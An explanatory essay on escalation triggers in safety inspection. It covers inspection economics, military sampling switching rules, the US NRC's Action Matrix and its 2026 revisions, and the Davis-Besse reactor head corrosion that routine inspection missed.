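# Escalation triggers in safety inspection and their use in frontier AI audits

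## What an escalation trigger is and why inspectors need one

An escalation trigger is a condition that permits or requires safety inspectors to move from routine inspection to deeper inspection. Routine inspection applies to every operator, whatever its record. Deeper inspection goes beyond this in scope, time, access or expertise. Many triggers include a threshold, the value or count at which the trigger fires. Regulators of nuclear reactors, merchant ships, coal mines, hospitals and aircraft factories all use escalation triggers. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and auditing them now raises the question of what should permit or require an outside auditor to look deeper.

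### Why inspectors do not look deeply everywhere

Going by compliance records, most deep inspections would find nothing. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) followed 107,705 American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 2007 to 2013, and the plants counted as compliant in 95.6% of the quarterly records. Inspecting them all in depth would have cost the regulator a great deal of money. It would also have cost the plants some, since an inspection can mean shutting down a production line.

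The law can also keep inspectors out. According to *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), the Fourth Amendment requires inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to conduct at least the first rounds of an inspection from outside the perimeter fence, using remote sensing devices. Where the law protects premises in this way, inspectors need a reason to enter, and a trigger can supply one.

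The compliance figure needs a caveat, because a plant usually counts as compliant until someone catches it breaking the rules. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, that only 3% of the sources labelled fully compliant with air pollution limits were. More frequent visits may not fix this. In Heyes's model, firms respond to frequent inspection by making themselves harder to inspect, for instance by adding clean but redundant areas for inspectors to sample. More thorough inspection leads them to make their plants easier to inspect. He concludes that agencies should inspect less often and more thoroughly than the standard theory suggests.

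A regulator can also offer a light routine as a reward. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does this in its standard for checking manufactured goods, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). A producer with consistently good quality can earn smaller samples, and inspectors may skip some of its batches.

Routine inspections can only be so light. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that has gone a long time without an audit and starts to suspect that the inspector is unwilling to investigate. If the gap lasts long enough, the firm may expect very little enforcement, even though the inspector's capacity has not changed. A clean audit raises the firm's expectation of enforcement, because it shows that the inspector can still carry one out.

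### Harrington's two groups

Extra inspections do little if the regulator spreads them without regard to which sites need them. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose where to go, half of the plants received fewer than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Using simulations, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the visits the regulator chose caused three times more pollution abatement than the same number of random visits.

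That result is about finding the right plants. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington gave a different reason for unequal scrutiny, that it changes how firms behave before anyone visits. He wanted to explain why firms complied most of the time even though penalties were rare and small. Connecticut regulators, in figures from his paper that Heyes repeats, recorded about 800 known violations in an average year and assessed penalties in 21 cases, at an average of $221. Regulators often could not simply raise the fines, because statutes capped them or because severe, rarely used penalties looked capricious.

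Harrington's regulator sorts firms into two groups. Group 1 faces rare inspections and small fines, group 2 frequent inspections and larger fines. A firm caught violating in group 1 moves to group 2, and a firm found compliant in group 2 gets a chance of moving back. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, put numbers on this for a laboratory test. In one of their set-ups:

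- Compliance costs a firm 200 per period.
- In group 1 the chance of an inspection is 20% and the fine is 50.
- In group 2 the chance is 50% and the fine is 300.
- A firm that passes an inspection in group 2 returns to group 1 with probability 90%.
- After each period there is a 90% chance that the game continues.

A firm in group 2 that considered only the current period would violate, because complying costs 200 and the expected fine is only 150. A firm that also considered later periods would comply. If it violated, it would stay in group 2 at an expected 150 a period, for an expected total cost of 1,500. If it complied until it returned to group 1 and violated there, its expected total cost would be about 877. Economists use the term "leverage" when a firm complies even though the expected fine is smaller than the cost of complying.

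A firm that follows the cheaper course spends about 31% of its time in group 2, and across both groups inspectors visit it in about 29% of periods. Suppose they instead visited in 29% of periods regardless of its record and charged the larger fine every time. The expected fine would be about 88, well under 200, so the firm would never comply. In this example, sorting by record gets the firm to comply about 31% of the time with the same inspection effort.

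De-escalation, the return from deeper to routine inspection, is part of what makes the threat of escalation work. If the chance of returning to group 1 falls from 90% to 10%, complying in group 2 costs about 1,737 in total, more than the 1,500 for violating, so the firm stops complying. In this model, firms with very low compliance costs always comply and firms with very high costs never do. Cason and Gangadharan point out that firms with middling costs cheat while they are in the "good" group.

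When Cason and Gangadharan ran the game with 114 undergraduates, the students responded in the predicted direction but less sharply. In the set-up above, theory predicts no compliance in group 1 and full compliance in group 2; the students complied 11% and 63% of the time. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their costs. In *Regulatory dealing*, Heyes and Rickman suggest a rival explanation of the puzzle, that the EPA may tolerate violations in some areas in exchange for compliance in others.

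The field evidence is more favourable. The EPA can designate plants with serious or repeated violations as high priority violators, which brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. Blundell and colleagues estimated that ending this kind of history-based enforcement would raise pollution damages by 164% if total fines stayed constant. The figure comes from simulating a fitted model. The whole effect can't be credited to closer inspection, because the EPA also raises fines.

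Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) describe a related idea, the enforcement pyramid, in *Responsive regulation*. A regulator begins at the base with persuasion and, as *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* summarises it, keeps coercion as the last resort. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, argues that a legitimate authority seldom needs the top of the pyramid, since people know that it exists. The pyramid orders responses from mild to severe, but regulators also need a trigger to define when persuasion has failed.

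### Five kinds of trigger

The conditions that inspectors use in practice fall into roughly five kinds:

- Evidence seen on site: an inspector visiting a factory uncovers a breach of the Clean Air Act, and additional inspections follow.
- A count or score: inspectors reject two batches out of five from the same supplier.
- A single event: in 2011 a closed valve at a Texas refinery caused a leak of benzene and other compounds, and the refinery became a high priority violator.
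- Elapsed time: a high priority violator fails to resolve its violations promptly, and the EPA puts it on a "watch list" (the agency used one until 2014).
- An inspector's judgement: a quality inspector ends a supplier's reduced inspection because "other conditions warrant" it.

The last example is a clause from the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E. Real rulebooks mix different kinds of trigger. The EPA's criteria for high priority violators included specific acts, such as failing to obtain a particular permit, and the much looser "violation by a chronic or recalcitrant violator". The US nuclear regulator combines counts and findings (deficiencies that an inspector has established and recorded) in a table called the Action Matrix.

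Any of these triggers can be permissive, allowing inspectors to go deeper, or mandatory, requiring them to. MIL-STD-105E has both kinds. When a supplier's quality drops, tightened inspection "shall be instituted". When quality has been good for ten batches and production is steady, reduced inspection follows only if somebody also considers it desirable. ISO's current standard likewise makes tightened inspection automatic but leaves reduced inspection to the discretion of the responsible authority.

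Mandatory triggers are useful because inspectors have reasons to hold back. Going deeper costs money and provokes the operator, and a mandatory trigger takes that pressure off the individual inspector. But an operator who knows the threshold can aim to stay just below it. Permissive triggers are harder to game and let inspectors use knowledge that no rule anticipated, which is presumably part of why the visits the Indian regulator chose did so much better than random ones. But inspectors need good information to use their discretion well, and Duflo and colleagues found that this same regulator knew little about how much the plants it regulated polluted.

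### What one simple rule catches and misses

The switching rule in MIL-STD-105E is a good example of how triggers go wrong because it is simple enough to calculate. A supplier delivers goods in batches, called lots. Inspectors draw a random sample from each lot and reject the lot if the sample contains too many defective items. If they reject two of any five or fewer consecutive lots, they must switch to tightened inspection, which has stricter criteria. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the same rule in ISO 2859-1, the international descendant of the military standard.

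Suppose that inspectors reject each lot with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least two rejections in five lots is one minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴

Inspectors apply the rule after every lot, so it also helps to know how long the trigger takes to fire. It fires when one rejection is followed by another within the next four lots. If *s* = (1 − *p*)⁴ is the chance that those four lots all pass, the average wait is (2 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*)) lots.

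| Chance of rejecting a lot | Chance of at least two rejections in five lots | Average number of lots before the trigger fires |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% | 128 |
| 10% | 8.1% | 39 |
| 20% | 26% | 13 |

If 5% is this supplier's normal rate, caused by chance in sampling, then a trigger that fires while the rate is still 5% is a false alarm, because nothing has got worse. The 2.3% chance applies to only one set of five lots, so a supplier that ships a lot every working day will set off about two false alarms a year.

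A miss is a real decline that does not fire the trigger. If the rejection rate doubles to 10%, any given run of five lots still has a 92% chance of not firing it. Some patterns never fire it. For example, if exactly every fifth lot from a supplier is rejected, the rejection rate is 20%, but no run of five lots contains two rejections.

The trigger usually fires eventually, so the practical question is how late. Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of a decline and the alarm. After a sudden jump to 20%, the average delay is 13 lots. That is under three weeks for a factory that ships daily, but 13 years for a regulator that applies the same rule to one pass-or-fail visit a year.

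This rule is worse at detecting slow degradation, a decline in small steps that are not alarming individually, than a sudden jump. Suppose the rejection rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point every ten lots. The chance of two rejections in a given five lots goes from 2.3% to 3.2%, then 4.2%, 5.4% and 6.7%. The probability that the trigger has fired reaches one half only at the 49th lot, when the rate is 9%, so in almost half of such cases fifty lots pass without an alarm while the rate nearly doubles. This happens because the rule counts only rejections in the last five lots, and nobody compares this month's rate with last year's. A CUSUM chart, a running total of evidence for a worse rate, addresses this by adding up small excesses until they cross a limit.

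A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. If a single rejection were enough, the average wait at a 20% rejection rate would fall from 13 lots to 5, but the supplier with the harmless 5% rate would cause a false alarm every 20 lots on average instead of every 128. Which threshold is better depends on the cost of deeper inspection and the harm done by a late alarm, neither of which the formula includes.

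False alarms do more damage when escalation is permanent. Cason and Gangadharan describe an extension of the two-group model in which repeat offenders enter a third group and never leave. This sharply reduces violations if inspections are perfect. If inspectors sometimes wrongly record a violation, sorting firms eventually achieves nothing, because every firm ends up in the third group and the regulator inspects them all in every period.

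MIL-STD-105E avoids this by returning the supplier to normal inspection after five accepted lots in a row. Luck can also end tightened inspection. Even if inspectors were still rejecting 20% of lots under the tightened criteria, the next five would all pass about a third of the time. Another American military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, also requires the supplier to have corrected the cause of the defects. Once inspectors have rejected five lots under tightened inspection, MIL-STD-105E stops acceptance under the standard until the supplier has taken corrective action.

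## US nuclear reactors and the Action Matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees the country's commercial reactors through its Reactor Oversight Process. Every plant receives the same minimum of routine inspection, called baseline inspection. The NRC gives each finding a colour for its effect on safety, from Green (very low) through White and Yellow to Red. It also gives colours to indicators that the operator reports every quarter. The NRC uses these colours to place the plant in one of the five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. Columns 2, 3 and 4 bring progressively deeper inspections, and a plant in Column 5 is not allowed to run.

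### Why the NRC chose fixed thresholds

Before 2000 the NRC relied much more on its managers' judgement. According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2022), senior managers met to decide which plants belonged on a "Watch List", and regional administrators could veto the group's decisions. Plants on the list usually shut down for a year or two to fix their problems, at a cost of perhaps $250–500 million. By the late 1990s the public, the industry and Congress were questioning how predictable and objective the NRC's decisions were.

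In 1998 the NRC's staff proposed scoring every finding for safety significance, adding up the scores in each area and comparing the totals with a threshold. The commissioners who head the agency had concerns about the scoring. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, proposed objective indicators with thresholds instead. As long as a plant stayed within the thresholds, its operator would handle problems on its own. NEI's performance bands became the columns of the Action Matrix.

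When the commissioners approved the plan for the new process in June 1999, they told the staff to stop studying how to assess "numerous problems of lower safety significance" that could together be significant. The NRC thus chose not to measure the risk from a steady build-up of small problems, which is a typical form of slow degradation. The commissioners did want the process to detect the breakdown of a whole programme, such as the one a plant uses to correct its own faults.

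The NRC then ran a six-month pilot at eight sites, two in each of its regions. A panel that included NEI and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, evaluated the results. The process took effect at all plants on 2 April 2000.

### Routine inspection and the quarterly indicators

At least two resident inspectors work at each site. They tour the plant, read control-room logs and follow maintenance. Specialists from the regional offices visit to inspect areas such as radiation protection. Staffing has been a problem. In its self-assessment for 2025, the NRC counted seven resident offices that were less than 90% staffed.

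Inspectors check samples. At a site with two reactors, for example, they might spend a year reviewing 19 to 25 of the operator's decisions that degraded safety equipment can still do its job. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes routine inspection as "indicative and not diagnostic", meaning that inspectors look for signs of a problem and leave the root cause to a deeper inspection. They should normally stop at the minimum sample, though they can do more if the equipment is important or the plant has been performing badly. They don't record good performance, because the NRC has no objective criteria for it.

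The indicators cover things that are easy to count. One of them is unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, calculated over the previous four quarters. In the original scheme it turned White above 3, Yellow above 6 and Red above 25. Suppose that a reactor runs for 8,000 hours in a year:

- Three unplanned shutdowns give 3 × 7,000 / 8,000 = 2.6, which is Green.
- Four give 3.5, which is White.
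- Seven give 6.1, which is Yellow.
- It takes 29 to reach Red.

A plant that went from no unplanned shutdowns a year to three would therefore stay Green. The calculation uses only the last four quarters, so it doesn't compare a plant with its earlier performance. A branch chief at the regional office also checks each plant's indicators and findings for trends every quarter, but this relies on one manager's judgement.

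Operators compile the indicators themselves, and inspectors compare a sample of the figures with the plant's logs. If the data are wrong or incomplete, the NRC can separately inspect whatever the indicator was supposed to measure.

### How a finding gets its colour

Inspectors first screen out issues that are no more than minor. The rest go through the Significance Determination Process, which for reactor equipment estimates how much the problem added to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

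| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|
| Green | less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | more than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a plant's normal chance of core damage is 2 in 100,000 per year, and would be 8 in 100,000 if a backup pump were broken all year. If inspectors find that the pump was broken for a month, the added risk is one twelfth of the difference of 6 in 100,000, or 5 in a million, which is rated White. The rating would have been Green if the pump had been broken for five days and Yellow if it had been broken for a full year.

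The thresholds come from guidance that the NRC already used to decide how much extra risk to accept when an operator wanted to change a plant's design. To set the White/Yellow threshold for an indicator, the staff took risk models of plants and increased one input, such as the rate of shutdowns, until the yearly chance of core damage had risen by 1 in 100,000. For the Yellow/Red threshold, they used a rise of 1 in 10,000. Findings are on the same scale, so a Yellow indicator is supposed to be about as serious as a Yellow finding. The Green/White threshold for indicators instead marks where performance leaves the normal range but is still acceptable.

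The designers made each step a factor of ten partly to limit false alarms and partly to give the operator and the NRC time to correct a decline before performance became unacceptable. But a problem can get several times worse without its colour rating changing.

Some areas, such as security, don't fit a model of core damage. Where the NRC couldn't base a threshold on risk, it set one according to how strong a response the problem would need.

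Findings above Green are rare. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (SECY-25-0045, 2025) reports 84 from 2015 to 2024, about eight a year nationwide. Of these, 65% either were evident without an inspection, for instance because equipment failed, or came from inspections after an event, follow-up on operators' reports, or the resident inspectors' yearly checks on how plants fix problems. The other 35% came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. If those two groups cover all 84 findings, other routine inspections of reactor equipment led to none in ten years. These inspections may have little value, or operators may keep their equipment in better order because inspectors look at it, but the count doesn't show which.

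### What each column brings

Findings and indicators belong to one of seven "cornerstones", such as preventing the events that start accidents (initiating events) or keeping backup equipment working (mitigating systems). The NRC calls every coloured result that counts towards a column an "input". The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), issued in May, sets these conditions:

| Column | Inputs | Deeper inspection |
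|---|---|---|
| 1 | All Green, or White findings that the operator identified itself | None |
| 2 | One or more other White inputs | 95001 |
| 3 | One Yellow | 95002 |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow, or one Red | 95003 |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |

The operator analyses what caused the problem and plans repairs, and Inspection 95001 is mostly a review of that work. Inspectors also verify that the operator has considered whether its safety culture, meaning the priority its people give to safety, played a part.

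In a 95002, inspectors also assess for themselves how far the problem extends through the plant and whether a weak safety culture contributed to it.

The 95003 inspection examines how broad and deep the plant's problems are. The operator is expected to pay for an outside assessment of its safety culture, and the NRC then either makes its own assessment or validates the outside one. Inspectors can begin before the operator has finished its analysis, so that the NRC can decide early whether the plant should keep running. The operator's senior managers also meet the NRC commissioners, normally within six months.

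These triggers are mandatory up to Column 4. Regional managers who want to do more or less than the column prescribes need approval from the NRC's top staff official, and the NRC publishes the reasons. Column 5, which covers unacceptable performance, is a matter of judgement. One example of such performance is a "loss of confidence" in the operator's ability to run the plant as designed.

The NRC can also inspect a plant more closely after a single event, whatever column the plant is in. Resident inspectors review simple events, such as a shutdown in which everything else worked. For significant events, the NRC follows its Management Directive 8.3, which combines fixed criteria with an estimate of how likely the event was to end in core damage, given what had failed. Depending on the result, the NRC sends a special inspection team, an augmented inspection team or an incident investigation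 team. It does this even if the operator wasn't at fault, but any failings the team finds go through the Significance Determination Process like other findings.

### Returning to routine inspection

A plant can't leave a higher column just by waiting for its indicators to improve. If an indicator returns to Green before the deeper inspection is complete, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the original colour, which stays open until the operator has met all the inspection's objectives. This avoids the weakness of MIL-STD-105E, under which a supplier can leave tightened inspection by luck.

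Leaving Column 4 takes longer. After the 95003 inspection, the NRC records the improvements the operator has committed to, and the plant stays in the column until inspectors have confirmed them, even if no inputs remain open. The NRC expects real improvement to take more than several quarters. For up to two years after the plant leaves the column, regional offices can keep some of the extra oversight, including up to 200 hours of direct inspection.

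A plant that returns to Column 1 gets the full routine inspection, because the Reactor Oversight Process has no lighter version for plants with good records. While preparing its 2025 proposals, the staff learned that other federal agencies use past performance to decide how much to inspect, and said it was taking steps to include this in its review.

### The 2026 changes

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The commissioners approved the resulting changes in two steps.

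In January 2026, the NRC's commissioners accepted the staff's recommendations on the Action Matrix in the *Staff Requirements* (2026) memorandum on SECY-25-0045. White inputs alone no longer move a reactor to Column 3, however many there are. White findings that the operator itself identified no longer count towards any column, although inspectors still check the repairs.

On 25 March, in a second memorandum, the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved a smaller programme of routine inspection and new criteria for deciding which issues are more than minor. The staff had proposed both in the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), or SECY-26-0014. Commissioners Crowell, Marzano (2026), Weaver and Wright all approved that paper in written votes and attached comments. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026)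 quotes Chairman Ho Nieh as saying that the changes "right-size our oversight program" and reflect the industry's high level of safety.

Routine inspection hours fall by 38%, though sources differ on what that figure covers. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* attributes it to these changes combined with savings made in 2025 and proposed cuts to security inspection. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), applies the 38% to safety inspection alone and gives a figure of 50% for security inspection. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) also reports two separate cuts.

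The NRC mainly argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections take many hours and find very little. It says operators have strong programmes in emergency preparedness, radiation protection and security. Routine inspections in those areas produced 35% of the 84 findings above Green. That is only about three findings a year for the whole country, which is consistent with strong programmes. But if the NRC had stopped these inspections in 2015, it might have missed about a third of the decade's more serious findings.

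The commissioners didn't make every cut the staff offered. They kept a regular team inspection of how well each plant finds and fixes its own problems, but with two inspectors instead of four, every three years, at an average of 35 hours a year. In 2023 they had refused to lengthen the interval from two years to three. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of NRC staff slides by Obadina and Siwy, compares the version they chose with a purely reactive one that would have no regular hours.

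### Three White inputs, before and after

The earlier rules are in the October 2024 edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*. Under them, three White inputs at once in one cornerstone made it a "degraded cornerstone" and put the plant in Column 3. Here is how the two sets of rules treat a plant with three White findings about its backup equipment:

| Situation | October 2024 | May 2026 |
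|---|---|---|
| Inspectors identified all three | Column 3, inspection 95002 | Column 2, inspection 95001 |
| The operator identified one of them | Column 3, inspection 95002 | Column 2, inspection 95001 |
| The operator identified all three | Column 3, inspection 95002 | Column 1, none |
| All three stay open for more than five quarters and inspectors add a fourth | Column 4, inspection 95003 | Column 2, inspection 95001 |

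The last row shows that the NRC has also dropped a trigger based on elapsed time. In 2024, a cornerstone that stayed degraded for more than five quarters could move a plant to Column 4 once further White inputs appeared. In the 2026 edition, only the colours of a plant's inputs can move it to Column 4. The main remaining consequence of staying in Column 3 is that after three years the commissioners may invite the operator to a meeting.

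The staff justify the change by arguing that a White input represents a small risk, so the response to each one should be in proportion to that risk. This argument is weaker for Whites near the top of the band. Three findings that each add 9 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage add 27 in a million if the effects sum, which is 2.7 times the threshold for a single Yellow finding. Three findings near the bottom of the band would add only about 3 in a million, so the old rule sometimes called for too strong a response. Neither the old rule nor the new one adds up the estimated risks, which could distinguish these cases.

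The staff also noted that since 2015 no plant had moved to Column 3 by accumulating White inputs, and that only two plants had entered Column 3 for any reason since 2016. They took this as evidence that the change is unlikely to hide a decline. The same record also means that the old trigger produced no false alarms in those years and took very little effort to keep. The NRC had already made the trigger harder to set off in December 2015. Before then, two White inputs were enough to degrade a cornerstone.

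White inputs added up at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, which went to Column 4 without any Yellow or Red inputs. Unplanned shutdowns in 2013 had turned two of its indicators White, and inspectors weren't satisfied with the operator's response. In September 2015 the NRC finalised a third White, a finding about safety relief valves, and moved the plant there. With the same three Whites, the 2024 rules would have put Pilgrim in Column 3, because both cornerstones involved belong to reactor safety and three Whites in one such broad area were enough. The 2026 rules would leave it in Column 2.

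The staff argued that operators have less reason to look for White problems if reporting one leads to a deeper inspection. They estimated that operators had identified about 20% of White findings over the decade. They also listed the counterargument that operators must already look for such problems and record them, so they may not need a reward.

The staff acknowledged other drawbacks. Declining performance could go unnoticed when some Whites don't count. A plant could stay in Column 2 for longer than it should, and without a 95002 nobody from the NRC would independently check whether its safety culture was to blame. Inspectors may also have to spend time arguing with operators about who found a problem first. The staff responded that inspection 95001 already expands when there are several Whites, and that managers can depart from the Action Matrix if a plant needs more. But a manager now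 has to argue for the deeper inspection and get it approved, whereas previously it followed automatically.

The recommendations NEI sent to the NRC in October 2024 dealt more with routine inspection than with the Action Matrix columns. NEI asked the agency to assess the value of each routine inspection and to remove duplicate requirements. NRC staff said nearly all of NEI's suggestions matched feedback from inside the agency.

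### Counting small findings

The NRC has one trigger that adds up small problems. Inspectors label findings, including Green ones, by underlying cause. Two of the labels are "human performance" (such as a worker not following a procedure) and "problem identification and resolution" (such as failing to fix a known fault). If a site has 20 findings of the first kind or 12 of the second in 12 months, the NRC declares a "cross-cutting theme". It checks twice a year, for the 12 months ending in June and in December. If the same theme appears at three checks in a row, the NRC opens a "cross-cutting issue".

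A third label covers workplaces where employees are afraid to raise safety concerns, and its threshold is much lower. One finding is enough for a theme if the problem affected more than one person, but the NRC doesn't open an issue until the fourth check in a row.

The count is slow to detect a decline. Suppose a site that normally gets 10 human-performance findings a year starts getting 20 a year from 1 January, spread evenly. The 12 months to June contain 15 findings, too few for a theme. The 12 months to December contain 20, enough for the first theme. The third theme comes the following December, so the detection delay is 24 months. If the decline starts on 1 February instead, the first December count falls just short of a theme and the delay is 29 months. The review meeting takes place about seven weeks after the end of the year.

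Real findings arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random with an average of 20 a year, the site has a 53% chance of reaching 20 at any one check. Its chance of reaching 20 at three given checks in a row is only about 23%, even though its rate of findings has doubled.

Opening an issue doesn't move the plant to another column either. Inspectors follow it up, and if the issue remains at the next assessment, the NRC can ask the operator to have its safety culture assessed. Regional staff can do some extra follow-up earlier, starting from the second theme.

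The trigger has rarely fired. Between 2015, when the NRC last raised the thresholds, and the staff's review in 2025, sites exceeded the two totals 12 times and a narrower threshold (six findings with the same detailed cause) another 6 times. The NRC opened two issues in that period. The criteria used before 2015 would have produced 89 themes, half of them lasting for only one check. The staff concluded that operators were correcting these problems without the NRC's help. Chance could produce a similar pattern, since a site close to the threshold will often be above it at one check and below it at the next. Some inspectors told the staff that the programme doesn't work because its thresholds are too high.

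There is evidence that themes help to predict declines in performance. A 2014 NRC review concluded that cross-cutting issues did not come before such declines. A later review looked at themes and found that sites with one were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within the next year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have led to an accident. NRC staff used this to argue against abolishing the programme, which some in the industry wanted. But an issue opens a full year after the first theme, when the year that the theme helps to predict is already over.

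In January 2026 the commissioners approved dropping the detailed causes, which had taken inspectors a lot of time to assign. That also removed the narrower threshold, leaving only the totals of 20 and 12.

The cut in inspection hours could make these totals much harder to reach. If findings fall in proportion to hours, a site that would have had 20 human-performance findings would now have about 12, and its chance of reaching the threshold at a given check would drop from 53% to about 3%. To have the same 53% chance now, a site would have to perform badly enough to have produced 32 findings under the old hours. By the same proportion, 12 problem-resolution findings would become about 7.

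The true effect could be smaller, because the NRC says it cut inspections that seldom found anything. But the new screening criteria work in the same direction as the cut in hours. The NRC expects them to reduce the number of documented findings of very low significance, which make up most of the findings that count toward this trigger.

In January, before approving the cut in hours, the commissioners told the staff to re-evaluate the thresholds for themes or propose another objective method. The edition issued in May still uses thresholds of 20 and 12. Reducing them by 38% would give about 12 and 7.

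## Davis-Besse and the corrosion that routine inspection missed

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped sideways. Solid steel should have held it in place. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) describes a cavity covering 20 to 30 square inches that went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining 3/16 of an inch thick. While the reactor was running, this lining had held back water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, although it wasn't designed to do so.

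The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. The General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) ranks the incident as the industry's most serious safety issue since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles let the control rods through the lid. One had cracked, and water leaked onto the steel. Leaking water usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals that do little harm. If the water stays liquid, the acid can corrode carbon steel quickly. NRC inspectors later concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years.

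Engineers had considered this kind of failure in 1993. The industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that somebody would notice a leaking nozzle well before the lid was in danger. An industry report predicted that corrosion could continue for six years before it exceeded safety limits. But tests of leaking nozzles showed that acid could remove up to 4 inches of steel a year, a result few NRC staff knew about. At that rate the acid would go through the lid in 20 months, and the plant normally inspected the lid only when it refuelled, about every two years.

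### The signs in order

| When | Sign | Who knew | Rule that applied | Why it led no further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Boric acid on the lid, some of it rust-coloured | Plant engineers | Plant procedure: remove deposits and check for corrosion | Engineers assumed that dry acid would not corrode a hot lid |
| 1998 | More deposits, a larger share of them red-brown | Plant engineers | The same procedure | Engineers blamed old leaks from joints above the lid |
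| Late 1998 to 1999 | Leakage from unidentified sources rose from under 0.1 to 0.8 gallons a minute | Plant staff, NRC resident inspectors and their branch chief | Licence limit of 1 gallon a minute | The rate stayed below the limit |
| November 1998 to early 2002 | Boric acid clogged the air coolers, which needed 28 cleanings | Plant staff, resident inspectors and branch chief | Plant guideline: clean the coolers when air pressure falls to a set level | The guideline did not require anyone to find the leak |
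| Late 1998 to 2002 | Boric acid, and from May 1999 rust, clogged the filters of radiation monitors | Plant staff, resident inspectors and branch chief | Licence rule: shut down if both sets of monitors stay out of service for six hours | Staff kept changing filters, and the NRC relaxed the rule |
| April 2000 | About 15 gallons of red-brown deposits had come out of the inspection holes | Plant engineers and the NRC's senior resident inspector | NRC guidance: follow up problems significant for safety | The inspector did not think it was significant and trusted the plant to deal with it |
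| February 2001 | A one-line summary of the April 2000 deposits | NRC team checking how the plant fixed its problems | None: the team chose which problems to examine | The summary did not mention the colour or the amount |

Leakage did exceed one threshold, the plant's own limit of 0.75 gallons a minute, in April 1999. The operator, FirstEnergy, briefly shut down the reactor and repaired the main known source, a set of relief valves that had been leaking into the containment building since a modification the previous October. Leakage then fell, but only to three to five times its 1995–1998 average, and the coolers and filters continued to clog. The NRC task force concluded that FirstEnergy had not vigorously pursued the remaining sources.

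The radiation monitors were meant to detect leaks. In 1999 a laboratory found that the rust on their filters was so fine that it had probably come from a very small steam leak. FirstEnergy moved the points where the monitors sampled the air and installed large filters to clean the air before it reached the monitors. It also asked the NRC to relax the shutdown rule, and the agency agreed in November 1999. The NRC manager who handled the request did not know that the monitors kept clogging.

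During the April 2000 outage, the plant's video camera got stuck in deposits on the lid, and workers on the tape talked of "mountains" of boron. They washed the lid with hot water, but a large amount of acid remained near the centre. The plant's newsletter announced that the lid was clean, and the plant's quality auditors praised the cleaning after reading the paperwork, without looking at the lid or the tapes.

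When the NRC team arrived in February 2001, two and a half years had passed since the last inspection of this kind. The task force thought a more timely inspection might have exposed the plant's weak efforts to find the leak. In 2026, the commissioners chose an even longer interval of three years.

### What the NRC's assessments showed

The NRC's regional staff considered Davis-Besse a good performer throughout these years. The Reactor Oversight Process began in the same month as the 2000 outage, and under it inspectors recorded numerous Green findings at the plant, none about leakage or boric acid. The leakage indicator was set to turn White at 0.5 gallons a minute, half the licence limit, and the plant never exceeded that level after the indicator came into use.

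The 1999 leak rate of 0.8 gallons a minute would have been rated White if the indicator had existed then, and the NRC would have carried out a deeper inspection. That inspection might still have missed the leaking nozzle. The relief valves had caused most of the increase in leakage, so the inspectors could have accepted the valve repair and left.

Information was also lost between inspectors and managers. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 discussed the leakage or its effects, but the summary that managers used to assess the plant included only two entries from them. Both were favourable to the operator, and neither mentioned that the source of the rust was still unknown.

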